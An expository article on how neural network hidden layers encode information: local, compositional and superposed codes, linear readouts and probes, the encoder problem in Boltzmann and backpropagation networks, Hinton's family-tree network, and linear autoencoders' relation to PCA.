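# How neural networks compress information into distributed hidden codes

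## Local and distributed codes in a hidden layer

A hidden code is the pattern of activation values that a hidden layer of a neural network produces for an input. A network's designers choose what its inputs (such as pixels or words) and outputs (such as a label or the next word) represent, but training determines what the hidden layers represent. The resulting codes are often hard to interpret, because training may spread one property of the input over many units and use the same unit to help represent many properties. The spreading is easiest to study in a layer too narrow to give every item its own unit, and researchers have been building networks with such layers since the 1980s.

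Each unit in a layer multiplies the values of the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a layer of width m, the outputs of the m units, listed in order, form the activation vector, a point in m-dimensional space. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps that lower a measure of error. In an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, that measure is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between input and output. This error does not directly constrain the hidden code, as long as the output layer can rebuild the input from it.

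A readout is a function that recovers information from a hidden code. The simplest kind, a linear readout, computes a weighted sum of the activations and may then compare it with a threshold. Linear readouts matter because every unit in the next layer also starts with a weighted sum, so anything a linear readout can extract is available to the rest of the network in one step.

### Coloured shapes in four codes

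Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, define a local representation as one that gives each entity its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps to represent many entities. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2023), in a paper also titled *Distributed Representations*, argues that this second definition treats two quite different strategies as one. He uses an example that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989, in which a set of on-off units represents coloured shapes.

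Suppose each stimulus has one of four colours and one of four shapes, so there are sixteen possible stimuli. The table shows four of them in each of Thorpe's codes, with 1 for a unit that is on. The patterns in the last two columns are one choice among many.

| Stimulus | Local (16 units) | Semi-local (8 units) | Semi-distributed (6 units) | High-distributed, or dense (4 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
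| Green square | 1000 0000 0000 0000 | 1000 1000 | 110 110 | 0011 |
| Green circle | 0100 0000 0000 0000 | 1000 0100 | 110 011 | 1100 |
| Red square | 0000 1000 0000 0000 | 0100 1000 | 011 110 | 0101 |
| Red circle | 0000 0100 0000 0000 | 0100 0100 | 011 011 | 1010 |

The local code has one unit per combination. The semi-local code has a unit for each colour and a unit for each shape, and a stimulus switches on one of each. The dense code assigns each combination an arbitrary pattern over four units, which is enough because four bits distinguish sixteen cases. Each code needs fewer units than the one before it, but Olah objects to ranking them from least to most distributed because the semi-local and dense codes save units in unrelated ways. The semi-local code uses composition, representing colour and shape as independent properties that can be combined. The dense code, like the local code,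 treats "green square" as a single indivisible item, but it saves units by making the items share them, which is called superposition.

Thorpe's semi-distributed code mixes local and distributed coding. Any colour can still combine with any shape, but the four colours share three units and the four shapes share another three. In the table, green turns on the first two colour units (110) and red the last two (011). For this example, blue is 101 and black is 111. No single unit represents green, but the sum of the first two units minus the third exceeds 1.5 only for green. This works only when one colour is present at a time, because green and red together would turn on all three units, which is the pattern for black.

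### What a linear readout can extract, and what carries over to new cases

A linear readout can select any set of stimuli from the local code by putting weight on the units for those stimuli. Olah's example is a unit that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. A linear readout of the semi-local code cannot make this kind of selection, known as exclusive or (XOR). It adds a colour weight and a shape weight, so the scores of green square and red circle always add up to the same total as the scores of green circle and red square. No threshold can therefore have both scores from one pair above it and both from the other below. The semi-local code does let a readout select any single colour or shape using just one unit.

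With the dense code in the table, the groups of stimuli that a linear readout can separate depend on which pattern happens to be assigned to each stimulus. The two green patterns add up to 1111, and so do the two red ones, so by the same argument no linear readout can separate green from red. A linear readout can separate the shapes, because the last unit is on only for the two squares, and the XOR grouping, because the third unit encodes it. A thresholded sum can still pick out any one stimulus.

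Olah also warns about linear probes, the readouts that researchers fit to a trained network to test what it represents. A probe for "red" would succeed perfectly on the local code, even though that code has a separate unit for each of the four red things and no unit or direction reserved for red. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network represents redness as a separate property.

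The codes also differ in how well a readout generalizes to unseen stimuli. Suppose a readout for shape is fitted on the two green stimuli and tested on the red ones. In the semi-local code, the readout puts a positive weight on the square unit and a negative weight on the circle unit, and both weights also work for the red stimuli. In the local code, the red stimuli activate units on which the readout has no weight. In the dense code, the natural readout adds the last two units and subtracts the first two, which gives +2 for the green square, −2 for the green circle, and 0 for both red stimuli.

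Neuroscientists use this test on real neurons. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, describe two extremes for four stimuli. If the activity vectors sit at the corners of a square, with colour along one side and shape along the other, a linear readout for shape fitted on red objects also works on blue ones, but no linear readout can compute XOR. If the vectors sit at random positions, a linear readout can compute XOR, but the shape readout fitted on red objects fails on blue ones. Their recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys fit neither extreme. In one monkey, linear readouts from 205 usable neurons could decode nearly all 35 ways to split the task conditions into equal halves, but only a few of those splits, most clearly the shape of the visual cue, carried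 over to new conditions. In the other monkey, the task rule carried over and the shape did not, although both animals performed the task equally well. A population can thus encode a few properties in compositional form within a code that is otherwise rich and irregular.

Hinton and colleagues had already seen that sharing units can help or harm learning. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the weights on the units active for "chimpanzee". The pattern for "gorilla" uses many of the same units, so the network's expectation about gorillas changes too. This effect is generalisation when the items are alike and interference when they are unrelated. A local code has neither, because changing the chimpanzee unit's weights doesn't affect the gorilla unit's weights.

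Composition becomes ambiguous when two objects are present at once. A green square with a red circle switches on the units for green, red, square and circle, and so does a green circle with a red square. The local code distinguishes the two scenes. Hinton and colleagues addressed this ambiguity by giving each role in a scene its own group of units, so that the agent and the object of "chimpanzees like onions" are represented by different units.

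### Why composition and superposition compete

A layer cannot have the full benefit of both strategies because m on-off units have only 2^m patterns. If n properties can occur in every combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n can be at most m. If only one item is present at a time, the layer can represent up to 2^m items.

A network can represent properties with fewer units when only a few of them are present at a time. If at most two of 100 properties can be present together, there are 5,051 possible cases (none, one of 100, or one of 4,950 pairs), and 13 on/off units, which have 8,192 patterns, are enough to tell them apart. If the properties could occur in any combination, this would take 100 units. Olah describes the combinations that never occur as holes in the space of patterns, which the network can use to store something else. Superposition is therefore associated with sparse features,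 those that are nonzero on few inputs. This count doesn't show how hard the stored features are to read back, and Olah notes that retrieving items packed this tightly takes a nonlinear step.

### Features as directions

Real activations are graded, not on or off, and with graded values the natural building block of a code is a direction in activation space. A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as the presence of a dog or a positive tone. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector h is a sum of feature directions wᵢ, each scaled by its feature's value fᵢ:

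h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) divides the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: decomposability, that the code consists of features that can be understood independently, and linearity, that each feature has a direction. The features may be highly nonlinear functions of the input, as long as the step from features to activations is linear. The paper's main argument for linearity is that layers consist mostly of weighted sums, so a unit can select a linearly stored feature in one step.

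Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that this argument slides from one claim to another. Linear representation is the equation above. Linear accessibility is the further claim that for each feature there is a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with h comes close to fᵢ. Substituting the sum for h shows what the second claim requires:

⟨bᵢ, h⟩ = fᵢ⟨bᵢ, wᵢ⟩ + (the sum of fⱼ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩ over all other features j)

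The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Overlap between two feature directions doesn't by itself cause interference. With w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1), the probes b₁ = (1, −1) and b₂ = (0, 1) recover both values exactly, since each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. But no choice of probes can cancel all the interference for more than m freely varying features in m dimensions. The table of products ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩ would need ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which takes as many dimensions as there are features. Superposition, in its exact sense, is the storage of more recoverable features than dimensions, along directions that overlap.

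*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives some theoretical support for the hypothesis. It examines the form a code must take if linear readouts trained on some combinations of properties are to work on all of them. For two-valued properties, and under the strong assumption that every permitted training set leads to the same predictions, it proves that the code must be a sum of one vector per property, with different properties changing the code in orthogonal directions. Where k properties have n values each, such a code describes nᵏ combinations with only n·k vectors. Trained vision models fit this form only partly. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, the sums accounted for 0.4 to 0.6 of the variance that the readouts use, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models that fit the form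 more closely also did better on unseen combinations, though this is only a correlation.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic, and it is easy to take such neurons as proof of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give a simple counterexample. Store two features in two units, one in each, so that h = (f₁, f₂). Then rotate the code by 45 degrees. The units now hold

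(f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both units respond to both features. The feature directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, are still at right angles, so a readout along each one returns the original value without interference. The layer represents two features in two dimensions, so it has not compressed them. Rotating the axes can change whether the neurons look mixed without changing the angles between the feature directions.

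In some layers the axes are arbitrary. If we rotate a language model's word embeddings (the vectors it assigns to words) and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, the network behaves identically. The axes are not arbitrary in a layer with a ReLU. Applied to the rotated code above, a ReLU would turn every negative value of the first unit into zero, so the inputs (0, 1) and (½, ½) would give the same activations. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis, because the ReLU encourages features to line up with single units, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

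### Autoencoders that compress and autoencoders that expand

Two kinds of network are central to the study of hidden codes, and they have nearly the same name but work in opposite directions. One of them, the bottleneck autoencoder, takes in d features, passes them through a hidden layer of m units, where m < d, and tries to reproduce them at the output. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes the task as squeezing many features through fewer hidden units. In the toy versions, the experimenter generates the features, so they know how many there are, what values they take and how often each is active, and they want to find out how the hidden layer encodes them.

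A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a code, the activation vector of another trained network. Its hidden layer is usually wider than that vector, but training lets only a few of the hidden units, called latents, be active at a time. Each latent adds its own direction to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation. If the linear representation hypothesis holds and the features are sparse, these directions may come to match the feature directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the outputs of two large text-embedding models. Researchers choose the number of latents, so it does not measure how many features there are.

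Nobody has measured how many features a trained network's hidden layer has to carry. Peng and colleagues treat the number as unknown but probably far above the few thousand dimensions of a typical embedding. A layer of 4,000 units would be a severe bottleneck for 100,000 features but no bottleneck for 1,000. The count also depends on the definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input", which admits arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car, and "any property a human can understand", which excludes properties that networks have discovered but people have not. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

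In a small bottleneck, researchers can check all of this directly by listing the features, inspecting the direction that training gave each one, and measuring how well a given readout recovers them. It is not yet known how far findings from such networks also hold for layers thousands of units wide, where researchers must infer the features, and even how many there are, from the code itself.

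## One-hot patterns passed through a few hidden units

A one-hot pattern switches on one unit of a layer and leaves the others off. A network that receives only such patterns never has two features active at once, so its hidden layer only has to give each pattern a code that the output layer can tell apart from the others. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) called this the encoder problem. They used it to test a new learning algorithm because they knew what the best solution looked like and that it was not trivial to find.

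### The encoder problem

The network has two groups of N visible units and a group of m hidden units between them, with m smaller than N. A network with four units in each visible group and two hidden units is called a 4-2-4 encoder. The visible groups have no direct connections, so information can pass between them only through the hidden units. In every training pattern, one unit in the first group and its counterpart in the second are on. After training, switching on a unit in either group should turn on its counterpart in the other.

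If two patterns had the same hidden code, the output units would receive the same signal for both and could not respond differently. N patterns therefore need N different codes. Since m on-off hidden units have only 2^m possible states, m must be at least log₂N. Four patterns need at least two hidden units, eight need three, and forty need six.

Ackley and colleagues used a Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random. A unit comes on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), where x is the weighted sum of its inputs and T is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. Connections carry signals in both directions with the same weight. The experimenters let the network settle by starting it at a high temperature and cooling it in steps.

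Training compares two conditions. In one, the experimenters hold the visible units at a training pattern and let only the hidden units vary. In the other, every unit runs freely. If units i and j are on together a fraction pᵢⱼ of the time in the first condition and p′ᵢⱼ in the second, the learning rule changes the weight between them by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ),

where ε sets the step size. The encoder runs used a cruder version that raised or lowered each weight by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of the difference. All weights started at zero, so the two visible groups had no agreed code to begin with.

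### How the codes form and collide

The eight visible units of a 4-2-4 encoder have 256 on-off patterns, only four of which are correct. In the first few training cycles, most weights became negative. The units within each visible group inhibited one another until usually only one per group was on, which cut the 256 patterns to 4 × 4 = 16. Connections within the visible groups are enough to do this, but the hidden units are needed to narrow the 16 combinations to the four matching pairs.

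The hidden units then developed positive weights to some visible units and negative weights to others, with roughly the same weight to a unit and its counterpart. The signs of a visible unit's weights to the two hidden units form its code. At this stage the network usually used some codes twice and others not at all. In Ackley and colleagues' example, the first and fourth units of each group shared a code after 60 cycles, with a negative weight to one hidden unit and a positive weight to the other.

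Resolving these collisions took the longest. Two visible units with the same code receive the same input from the hidden layer, so they often come on together when the network runs freely. They are almost never on together in the training patterns, so the learning rule keeps lowering the weight between them. As they inhibit each other more strongly, their codes move apart. Ackley and colleagues also saw unused codes end up one bit away from the colliding ones, but they called the mechanics subtle and did not explain them. Once every pattern had its own code, the weights grew and the solution became stable.

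In all 250 runs, the 4-2-4 encoder learned a different code for each of the four patterns. The median run took 110 cycles and the slowest took 1,810. The result does not depend on the Boltzmann procedure. In *Learning Representations by Recirculation*, Hinton and McClelland trained a 4-2-4 encoder by sending each pattern from the visible units to the hidden units and back, then correcting the difference between the original and the returned pattern. Over 100 simulations, training took an average of 48 weight updates and at most 202. Their network used one visible group as both input and output, which makes it a bottleneck autoencoder.

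### Spare units and tight fits

A 4-3-4 encoder has eight possible codes and needs four. Ackley and colleagues found that training quickly produced four different codes, then kept changing them until no two differed by only one bit. This happened in all 200 runs, with a median of 270 cycles. Of the 70 ways to choose four codes out of eight, only two have this property: the four codes with an even number of ones (000, 011, 101 and 110) and the four with an odd number.

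Wide spacing between codes probably helps because the hidden units are noisy. If 000 and 001 stood for different patterns, a single random flip would turn one into the other. When codes are two bits apart, one flip can't produce another pattern's code. The output can still be ambiguous, though, because 001 is one bit away from 000, 011 and 101.

cybertronai's *4-3-4 over-complete encoder*, one of a series of reruns of Hinton's early experiments produced by coding agents in 2026, gives weaker support. It used a faster, approximate form of Boltzmann training, and 18 of 30 runs reached one of the two well-spaced sets. In the other 12, at least two patterns shared a code. No run ended with four different codes that were too close together, but the program restarted training whenever it got stuck in such an arrangement, so this says little about what the learning rule itself prefers.

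The three hidden units of an 8-3-8 encoder have eight possible codes, just enough for its eight patterns. In 20 runs of 4,000 cycles each, Ackley and colleagues got all eight codes 16 times and seven codes the other four times. The median time to reach seven codes was 210 cycles, and to reach eight it was 1,570. Reaching eight takes longer partly because fewer assignments use every code. Of the 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, ways to give each of eight patterns one of eight codes, 40,320 use all eight and 1,128,960 use exactly seven, which is 28 times as many. The seven-code solutions are also local minima, where no small change to the weights helps, and they score almost as well as a perfect solution.

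According to *encoder.README*, a help file for the neural-network simulator SNNS, the training time of encoders with the minimum number of hidden units grows exponentially with N, the number of input units, and networks larger than 128-7-128 cause problems. Ackley and colleagues concluded that their algorithm suited tasks with many acceptable solutions, where no single unit or weight is essential.

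"A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines" (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) describes a 40-10-40 encoder, which connects two groups of 40 visible units through 10 hidden units. That is four more hidden units than the minimum needed to give each of the 40 patterns its own binary code. To test the trained network, the researchers held one visible unit on, let the rest of the network settle, and checked that only the matching unit in the other group came on. The network was correct 98.6% of the time when it was cooled more slowly than in training. Faster cooling produced more errors.

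The forty codes all differed from one another by at least two bits. This would rarely happen by chance, since among forty random ten-bit codes, about eight of the 780 pairs would be identical or one bit apart. Ackley and colleagues also compared the weights. Each visible unit has a vector of ten weights to the hidden units, and the cosine of the angle between two such vectors measures how similar they are. No pair had a cosine above 0.73, but randomly shuffling the same weights produced many pairs with cosines of 0.8 or more. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the weights, so training must have arranged them to keep the codes apart.

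### Codes with intermediate values

The hidden units of a Boltzmann machine have only two states. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a book chapter from 1986, gave the encoder problem to a network of graded units. Each unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which can take any value between 0 and 1, and there is no randomness. They trained the network by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output layer to calculate how each weight affects the error. For eight patterns and three hidden units, one run produced these codes:

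| Pattern | Input and target output | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10000000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 01000000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 00100000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 00010000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 00001000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 00000100 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 00000010 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 00000001 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If we plot the codes in a cube, patterns 2 to 5 sit at the four corners of the face where unit 2 is on. The other four sit at the midpoints of the opposite face's edges. The network could have solved the task using only zeros and ones, and Rumelhart and colleagues write that training often finds such a solution, but in this run and many others the network used intermediate values.

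In the forum thread *How can I reproduce a historical neural network result?*, Elser suspects that the values in the 1986 table were rounded to the nearest half. When he trained the same kind of network again, the codes changed with the random starting weights, and the intermediate values spread widely instead of gathering at 0.5. His test was informal, but it suggests that the codes have no special middle level.

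A linear readout can select a code only if a plane separates that code from all the others. Every corner of a cube meets this condition, but codes with intermediate values may not, even when they are all different. The eight codes in the table meet it because the four edge midpoints form a tilted square with no other code inside it. A ninth code at the centre of the cube would not meet it, since any plane with the centre on one side has at least one of the other codes on that side as well.

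Rumelhart and colleagues also built a network that cannot use such a simple readout. Two input units feed a single hidden unit, which feeds four more hidden units and then four outputs. The network has to turn each of four two-bit inputs into a one-hot output, so one activation value must carry all the information about which input it received. After 5,226 presentations the network had learned the following:

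| Input | Single hidden unit | Next four hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0010 |
| 11 | 0.2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0001 |
| 00 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1000 |
| 01 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0100 |

The two inputs have large weights of opposite sign. The first input alone drives the single unit to 0, and the second alone drives it to 1. When both are on, the weights nearly cancel, but the negative weight is slightly larger, so the sum is about −1.4 and the activation is 0.2. When neither is on, only a small positive bias remains, which gives an activation of 0.6.

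No single threshold can pick out 0.2, because any cut-off that includes 0.2 also includes either 0 or the higher levels. The four extra hidden units solve this by responding to different ranges of the single unit's activation. They turn the level back into a pattern over several units, so each output unit can respond to its own case. cybertronai's *Hinton Problems* (2026), the catalogue of the reruns, lists similar levels of 0.007, 0.167, 0.553 and 0.971 for the single unit.

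### How many codes fit in m units

These examples lead to a general count. Suppose a readout can distinguish L levels of activation in each hidden unit. A code is then a choice of one level for each of the m units, so there are at most

L × L × … × L = L^m

different codes. To represent N patterns, the layer needs L^m ≥ N, or m ≥ log N / log L. With L = 2 this is the log₂N minimum of the Boltzmann encoder. Three units with three levels each have 27 possible codes, and one unit with four levels has four.

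The number of levels a hidden unit can hold depends on how precisely the rest of the network can read its activation. Suppose activations run from 0 to 1 and the readout error is smaller than ε. Neighbouring levels must then be at least 2ε apart, so each unit has room for 1 + 1/(2ε) levels, rounded down. With ε = 0.05, each unit has 11 levels, so three units can hold 11³ = 1,331 codes. With ε = 0.0005, a single unit can hold 1,001. The number grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so a layer's width alone does not limit the number of patterns it can encode.

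Training may fall far short of this bound. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that one unit could in principle represent any number of patterns with different output levels, but that smaller differences between levels are harder to learn. Larger weights also pushed their units' outputs towards 0 or 1. The researchers suggested that a linear unit, whose output is its weighted sum, would have a wider range and could hold more values.

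The bound also leaves out the form of the readout. If three units used all 27 of their three-level codes, an output unit that thresholds a weighted sum could isolate only the eight codes at the corners of the cube. Two units are enough for any number of codes N if the codes are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane of the two units, and each output unit's weights point towards its own code. An output unit's score is then 1 for its own code and at most cos(360°/N) for any other, so a threshold between these values separates them. The margin shrinks quickly, from 0.29 for eight codes to 0.002 for a hundred, so precision again sets the limit. All of these counts assume that only one pattern is present at a time.

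### A code that followed the family tree

In the encoder problem, it doesn't matter which pattern gets which code. Swapping the labels of any two patterns leaves the task unchanged, so there are 40,320 equally good ways to assign the eight binary codes of an 8-3-8 encoder. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on one-hot inputs for which some codes were much more useful than others.

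Hinton's data described two family trees of the same shape, one with 12 English people and one with 12 Italians. The network received a person and a relationship and had to turn on the output units for everyone who matched. Given Colin and "aunt", for example, it had to turn on the units for Colin's aunts. It had one input unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. The person units and the relationship units each fed a separate layer of six hidden units. Both layers fed a central layer of 12, followed by another layer of six and then the 24 output units. Hinton chose one-hot inputs because they make all people equally similar, so nothing in the input indicates that Colin is English or belongs to the youngest generation.

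After training the network on 100 of the 104 possible questions, Hinton examined the weights from the inputs representing people to the six units that encoded them. Unit 1 mainly separated English from Italian. Unit 2 represented generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 represented the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same code as the Italian in the same position in the family tree. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the same network in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) to show that backpropagation can create useful features absent from the input.

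The network learned this code because of how the later layers had to use it, not because it was short of units. Five on-off units are enough to give 24 people different codes, and the network had six graded ones. For example, "father" leads from any person to someone one generation up. If a unit represents generation, the same weights can carry out that step for everyone, whereas with arbitrary codes the network would have to store each answer separately. Hinton calls a reusable step like this a micro-inference. In his example, the network infers from an old person and the relationship "husband" that the answer is also an old person. Because the two trees have the same shape, similar codes for matching people also let the network apply what it learned from one tree to the other.

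The same reasoning explains why none of the six person units represented sex. Each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer, and one of the six relationship units was devoted to it. Hinton expected that including a word like "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to represent the sex of the person in the question.

An encoder has to preserve the identity of every input, but this network only had to preserve information that changed an answer, so it did not need to give every person a different code. Colin and Charlotte, for example, are brother and sister, so they have the same parents, uncles and aunts. Of the two, only Colin is in a question about a sister, and only Charlotte is in one about a brother. The network could therefore give them identical codes and still answer all 104 questions.

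If the code captures the structure of the families, the network should also correctly answer questions left out of its training. Hinton trained it twice from different random weights and tested it on four such questions. It got all four right in one run and three in the other, though that is only eight test answers. Simple association between inputs and outputs would have failed, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer during training. cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task* reports an average of 1.9 correct out of four over ten runs. It is not a close check on Hinton's result, because four of those runs never fully learned their training data and the rerun used different units, a different error measure and slightly different trees.

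### What single units reveal

When an 8-3-8 encoder uses all eight binary codes, each hidden unit is on for exactly four patterns. Inspecting a unit shows which four, but not what the unit "means", because the task contains no property for it to represent. Apart from turning the unit on, the four patterns have nothing in common, and another run would group them differently. One unit narrows the possibilities from eight to four, and identifying the pattern takes all three units. Inspecting units also shows whether the network uses intermediate activation levels, and comparing whole codes shows how far apart they are.

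In Hinton's network, the people who activate a given unit have something in common. Hinton suggested describing a unit by the set of people for which it is active, which avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means. An observer then labels the unit by comparing that set with known facts about the families, which is easy with 24 people and a complete family tree.

To make the units easier to interpret, Hinton also reduced each weight by 0.2% after every update, so that weights that did little to lower the error shrank towards zero. The network could learn its training examples without this technique, called weight decay, and in fewer sweeps. Weight decay can also make units harder to interpret, because it favours small squared weights and so sometimes splits one job between two units with weights half the size.

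The cybertronai rerun used no weight decay, and its properties did not correspond one-to-one with units. Three of the six person units separated the nationalities, two followed generation and three distinguished the branches, with two units encoding both nationality and branch. The layer as a whole still encoded the same three properties that Hinton had found. The rerun changed too many other things to show that weight decay explains the difference.

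Inspecting units one at a time can also miss a property that is encoded across several of them. Hinton found no unit that encoded a person's sex, but a combination of the six units could have encoded it. Testing this would require fitting a readout to all six at once.

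## Linear and deep autoencoders that compress images and documents

An encoder network receives one active input at a time, but in a photograph every pixel has a brightness. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so a hidden layer can save space by leaving out what can be predicted from the rest of the image. In *Learning Internal Representation From Gray-Scale Images*, Cottrell, Munro and Zipser (1987) tried this on a real photograph using backpropagation.

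### A photograph in sixteen hidden units

Their network had 64 inputs for an 8-by-8 patch of pixels, 16 hidden units, and 64 outputs that had to reproduce the patch. They trained it on 150,000 random patches from one photograph of a research group. To compress the whole photograph, they cut it into non-overlapping patches and passed each one through the network.

Cottrell and colleagues limited how much information each hidden unit could carry by rounding its output to one of a fixed set of evenly spaced values. With 16 values, each unit carries 4 bits, so 16 units carry 64 bits for 64 pixels, or one bit per pixel, compared with eight in the original. At this eightfold compression, the squared error was 0.676% of the photograph's squared brightness. With 32 values (1.25 bits per pixel), it was 0.474%, and the picture looked about the same as without rounding. The most noticeable loss was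 the stripes on one man's shirt. They reappeared when the researchers used 32 hidden units, even with coarser rounding, so the narrow layer, not the rounding, had removed them.

The network also worked on some pictures it had not been trained on. At 1.5 bits per pixel, the error was 0.764% for a photograph of a Cadillac and 1.267% for a photograph of another group of people. Cottrell and colleagues expected it to do badly on images with very different statistics, such as text, but had not tested this.

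No hidden unit stood out as more important than the others. Their outputs all had about the same variance, and each unit accounted for a similar share of the error. The outputs also stayed mostly in the middle of their range, where the activation function is nearly linear, and a version of the network with purely linear units gave compatible results. These results suggested a comparison with an older linear method.

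### Principal components as a bottleneck code

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. It compresses the data by keeping each point's coordinates along the first m directions and dropping the rest. The variance of the coordinates typically falls off quickly, by orders of magnitude, whereas the sixteen hidden units in Cottrell and colleagues' network had about equal variance. Cottrell and colleagues conjectured that the units covered the same space as the first several principal components, but rotated in a way that evened out the variance.

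For linear networks, Bourlard and Kamp, in *Auto-Association by Multilayer Perceptrons and Singular Value Decomposition* (1988), and Baldi and Hornik, in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989), proved that the bottleneck does keep this space. Let x be an input of d values, each measured from its average. If the encoder weights form a matrix A with m rows and the decoder weights a matrix B with m columns, the hidden code h and the reconstruction x̂ are

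h = Ax and x̂ = Bh = BAx.

Every reconstruction is a weighted sum of the m columns of B, so it lies in a subspace of at most m dimensions. The point in a subspace closest to x is the perpendicular projection of x onto that subspace. The first m principal directions span the subspace with the smallest average squared error, and the remaining error is the total variance along the other principal directions.

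Baldi and Hornik also showed that the gradient vanishes when the network keeps some other set of m principal directions. Those points are saddles, where rotating a kept direction towards a dropped one with more variance lowers the error. The linear network therefore has no false minimum in which training could get stuck.

Bourlard and Kamp showed that nonlinear hidden units cannot lower the minimum error if the output units are linear. The reconstructions still lie in the subspace spanned by the columns of B, and a linear encoder already finds the point in that subspace closest to each input. The main network of Cottrell and colleagues also had nonlinear outputs, so the theorem applies exactly only to their linear version. It should be a good approximation for the main network, which behaved almost linearly.

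### Three pixels and two hidden units

Three neighbouring pixels in a row might vary in three uncorrelated ways. All three can rise together, along (1, 1, 1). The row can slope from bright to dark, along (1, 0, −1). The middle pixel can differ from the outer two, along (1, −2, 1). These directions are at right angles, and if the variances along them are 27, 8 and 3, they are the principal directions, in that order. A linear network with two hidden units should keep the first two and leave an average squared error of 3.

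One network that does so computes

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₃)/2,

and outputs (h₁ + h₂, h₁, h₁ − h₂). Its units represent average brightness and slope. A second network has the hidden units g₁ = h₁ + h₂ and g₂ = h₁ − h₂, and outputs (g₁, (g₁ + g₂)/2, g₂). Its units represent smoothed versions of the left and right pixels, and it fills in the middle pixel as their average.

| | Meaning of the two units | Variances of the units | Code for input (8, 3, 4) | Output |
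|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | Average brightness; slope | 9 and 4 | (5, 2) | (7, 5, 3) |
| Second network | Left pixel; right pixel | 13 and 13 | (7, 3) | (7, 5, 3) |

The two networks give the same output for every input. The error for this input is (1, −2, 1), which lies along the dropped direction.

The same change is possible in any linear autoencoder. Choose an invertible m-by-m matrix C, and replace the encoder A with CA and the decoder B with BC⁻¹. The hidden code changes from h to Ch, but

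(BC⁻¹)(CA) = BA,

so the reconstructions and the loss stay the same. The data determine the subspace, but not what any unit in it means. A linear readout fitted to either code can recover the slope exactly, as h₂ in the first network or (g₁ − g₂)/2 in the second. Someone who inspected the units one at a time would describe the two networks quite differently.

Baldi and Hornik expected C to look fairly random after ordinary training. They said this explained why earlier simulations had spread the work so evenly over the hidden units, and why researchers had been slow to notice the connection with PCA.

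### What weight penalties determine

Researchers often train networks with L2 regularisation, which adds λ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, worked out how it restricts C. Their argument uses the identity

‖A‖² + ‖B‖² = ‖A − Bᵀ‖² + 2 tr(BA),

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, Bᵀ is the transpose of B, and tr(BA) is the sum of the diagonal entries of BA. Changing C does not affect BA, so it can lower the penalty only by bringing A closer to Bᵀ. In the three-pixel example, the squared weights add up to 5.83 in the first network and 4.17 in the second. The minimum for the same output is 4, which a network reaches when its encoder and decoder are transposes of each other. With the penalty in place, the only matrices C that leave the loss unchanged are rotations and reflections.

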